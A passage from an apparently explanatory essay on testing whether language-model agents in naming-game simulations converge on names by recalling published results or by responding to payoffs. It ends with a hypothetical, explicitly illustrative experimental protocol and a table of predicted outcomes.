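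A few hundred answers per row would be enough to decide between these columns, without running a population. But a model may have learned a more general rule than "copy your partner". If it had learned "repeat what earned points and change what lost them", its answers would follow the last column, whether the rule came from its training text or from inference. Modern models have probably also been trained on the literature about games that reward people for choosing differently. A reversed game can therefore expose misplaced recall, but it can't prove that successful agents recalled nothing.

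Researchers can also try to reverse a known result by changing only who interacts with whom. In the experiments with people, groups in which each person had only four fixed partners did not reach a global convention. Passaro and colleagues simulated language agents with four fixed partners each, and in at least 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement.

This apparent departure from the human literature doesn't test recall, because the agents' prompts never mentioned a network and so gave them no reason to recall results about one. The simulations could also run for up to 100,000 population rounds, while the people played for a few dozen rounds at most. A proper test would tell agents in the prompt that they have the same four partners throughout, and would run for about as long as the people played. If the agents are reproducing the human results, those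 told about their fixed partners should stay divided more often than those with the same arrangement who aren't told.

### Replacing the model with a table

The final comparison replaces the language model with a table like the one Flint and colleagues used, which stores a choice probability for each of the 1,365 records an agent can have.

The comparison shows how much of the group's behaviour the table can explain. One would run populations of live and simulated agents from the same starting conditions, then compare how often each name wins and how long agreement takes. If live agents agreed much faster, for instance, something outside their records would have to be influencing them. Live and simulated runs matched closely in the few cases that Flint and colleagues checked, so single agents' responses to their records and the way agents meet left little of the group's behaviour there unexplained.

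The original prompt includes the round number, and an agent that remembered how naming games unfold might become more committed to a name as the game went on. Researchers could test for this by changing the round number while keeping the rest of the record the same. If the choice probabilities changed, the table would need an entry for each combination of record and round.

The table also offers a simpler way to remove preferences for particular names than swapping Q and M at random during live runs. Let *q*(*r*) be the probability of choosing M with record *r*, and let *r*′ be the same record with Q and M exchanged. The adjusted probability

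*q*\*(*r*) = ½[*q*(*r*) + 1 − *q*(*r*′)]

treats the two names alike.

What the table can't reveal is where its numbers came from. Training text affects the simulated population in two steps:

training text and prompt → table of probabilities → group outcome.

The second step also depends on the number of agents, who meets whom and chance. Suppose one model repeats a successful name because it has read that advice, and another because it has worked out the payoffs. If their tables are identical, their populations will behave identically too, so a researcher cannot tell the two explanations apart by observing the populations, however many runs they perform. Even an agent that wanted the whole group to agree might show this only by following the majority of its recent partners, which would already be part of the table.

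The group result nevertheless arises in the second step. Passaro and colleagues used a single table for GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he". When 1,000 agents mixed freely, "she" won 95% of the runs, and in larger populations it won them all. When each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71% of the runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The agents' responses to their records were the same throughout, so the change of winner came from the pattern of contacts. Such reversals were rare, occurring in two of the 42 combinations that always reached agreement.

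### A worked protocol

The following hypothetical protocol combines several of these designs. Nobody has carried it out, and its predictions are also illustrative. It starts from a historical model such as TypewriterLM, which can't have read the literature on naming games unless some of it leaked into its training data.

1. **Prepare three copies.** Give each copy additional training on the same amount of text. The plain copy reads unrelated material. The endings copy reads reports that groups in naming games end up using one name, with nothing about how players choose. The moves copy reads about players who choose whichever name most of their last five partners used, with nothing about how the group ends. None of the texts mentions the names used in the experiment.
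2. **Check what each copy knows.** Use perplexity to confirm that the endings copy expects agreement more than the others do, and that the moves copy expects players to follow their partners. Ask all three about the rules, the order of events and the scores, and continue only if they answer at least 80% of the questions correctly.
3. **Measure single agents.** Set up an ordinary and a reversed game, both with two teams of 12 and both described in prose. Record each copy's choice probabilities for all 1,365 records. With three copies, two games and two orders in which to list the names, this takes 16,380 prompts.
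4. **Run the populations.** Remove preferences for particular names from the tables, then simulate 1,000 runs for each copy and game. Repeat 20 runs of each with live agents, exchanging the two names at random on each turn so that neither has an advantage.
5. **Record how often partners match.** Use the last 72 interactions of each run. Agents choosing at random would match about half of the time, give or take six percentage points, so a rate above 80% counts as agreement and one below 20% as a split between the teams.

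The table gives the predicted percentage of matches in the ordinary game, followed by the percentage in the reversed game.

| Explanation of convergence | Plain copy | Endings copy | Moves copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents need to recall the outcome | 50, 50 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Agents need to recall the rule of following partners | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100, 100 |
| Agents respond to points | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

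Real agents would make occasional slips. If each one used a different name from its usual one 2% of the time, 100% would become about 96%, and 0% would become about 4%.

The first row assumes that agents who expect agreement find some way to choose the same name. The added reading doesn't tell them how, but they might do it by following their partners. If the endings copy followed its partners in the ordinary game but stopped when the payoffs changed, knowledge of the usual ending would have influenced its choices somewhat without overriding the points.

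If the plain copy instead reached 100% in both games, its habit of following letters would not have come from the added texts. It might have learned the habit from older books, or just be repeating the letters in its prompt. If a model passed the comprehension questions but scored 50% throughout, that would suggest it could describe the game but not play it. One could then repeat the experiment with a larger historical model. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training one and hoped to release it that summer.

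A plain copy that scored 100% in the ordinary game and close to 0% in the reversed one would be strong evidence against the critics' explanation, at least for that model. Its agents would have formed two different conventions without having read about naming games, and in one game the published ending would have lost them points. They could still have learned from old books to repeat what works, but almost any useful training text would contain that advice, and human participants usually know it before an experiment too.
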